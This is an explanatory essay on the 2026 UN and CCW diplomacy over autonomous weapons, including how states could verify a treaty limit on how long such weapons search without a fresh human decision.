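In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote shows broad government support for the idea, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a majority there cannot override a single state's objection in the CCW.

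The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva the following month. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold publishes through Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

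By his account, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", then an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

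On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though he did not name them in that report. The expert group may recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

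Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right about the mandate, which permits a binding limit on duration but gives any party two years to block one. Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now pursue them elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines. A separate treaty could be stricter and quicker, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out. South Korea made this argument in September when it urged other states to keep all the major powers in one process.

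### How could anyone check a time limit?

States would have to agree on what to measure before they could check it. The December draft mentions duration but does not specify when it starts. The table applies a hypothetical two-hour treaty limit to the three missions in the earlier example of the last human decision. Two are six-hour flights, one of which an operator approves in the final minute. The third is a fifteen-minute flight based on a six-hour-old approval.

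| Mission | Two-hour limit on flight time | Two-hour limit on time since the last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar weapon, no decision after launch | Broken | Broken |
| Munition with an operator who approves the strike | Broken | Met |
| Short flight on an old approval | Met | Broken |

A limit on flight time can rule out a strike that a person has just examined and still allow one that nobody has reconsidered for six hours. A limit on the time since the last human decision fits the problem better, but it is harder to check because inspectors cannot measure that time by looking at a weapon.

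An inspector can examine the size of a drone's fuel tank or battery, which limits how long it can search. But restricting endurance is a poor substitute for restricting how long a weapon operates without human control, since banning every munition that can fly for more than an hour would also ban those that an operator controls throughout.

A software timer could limit the search alone, but inspectors couldn't see it from outside, and a technician could change it after they left. Checking it properly would mean reading the code. Turkey has already stated that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft made exchanges about weapons reviews voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

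Testing could show whether a timer works without revealing how it works. As with tests on look-alikes, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would be evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Technicians could run most of these tests on the ground without firing anything. The results would apply only to the timer as tested and would not show how many hours a crew entered on the day of an attack.

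Records could fill part of that gap. Before launch, an armed force could calculate a digital fingerprint of the mission file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with a neutral body without revealing anything about the mission. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the file and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. They would still need evidence that the weapon had carried that file. Wreckage might provide it if the computer survived and was unencrypted, as in Zaporizhzhia. An air-defence crew that had tracked the weapon could also estimate how long it had been overhead.

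The December draft includes no such arrangement. It relies on states to investigate and report incidents through their own internal mechanisms, so a state that wanted to hide a long search would be investigating itself. This is a reason to expect little from a treaty limit between enemies. The limit could still have some effect, because most armed forces train their crews to follow the rules their governments have accepted, and a written limit gives a legal adviser a definite rule to cite.

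The 2023 directive, the December draft and the ICRC's working paper set no maximum duration in hours, though commanders may still have maximums in secret rules of engagement. They have a reason to keep such limits secret, because a radar crew that knows every weapon overhead disarms after two hours can switch off for two hours and then resume. That reason is weaker than it looks, because the attacker already benefits while the radar is off and can send another weapon after a fresh decision.

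A single time limit would also be too long for some targets and too short for others. A state could instead publish a standard, for example that a search must end when the chance that the target is still in the area falls below 80%. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment, the limit would be about 27 minutes for a truck that stays two hours on average, and about 27 hours for a ship that stays at anchor for five days on average. An enemy who read the standard could not work out the limit for a given mission without knowing the attacker's estimates. But the attacker would make those estimates, so a headquarters that wanted a longer search could assume that trucks stay longer.
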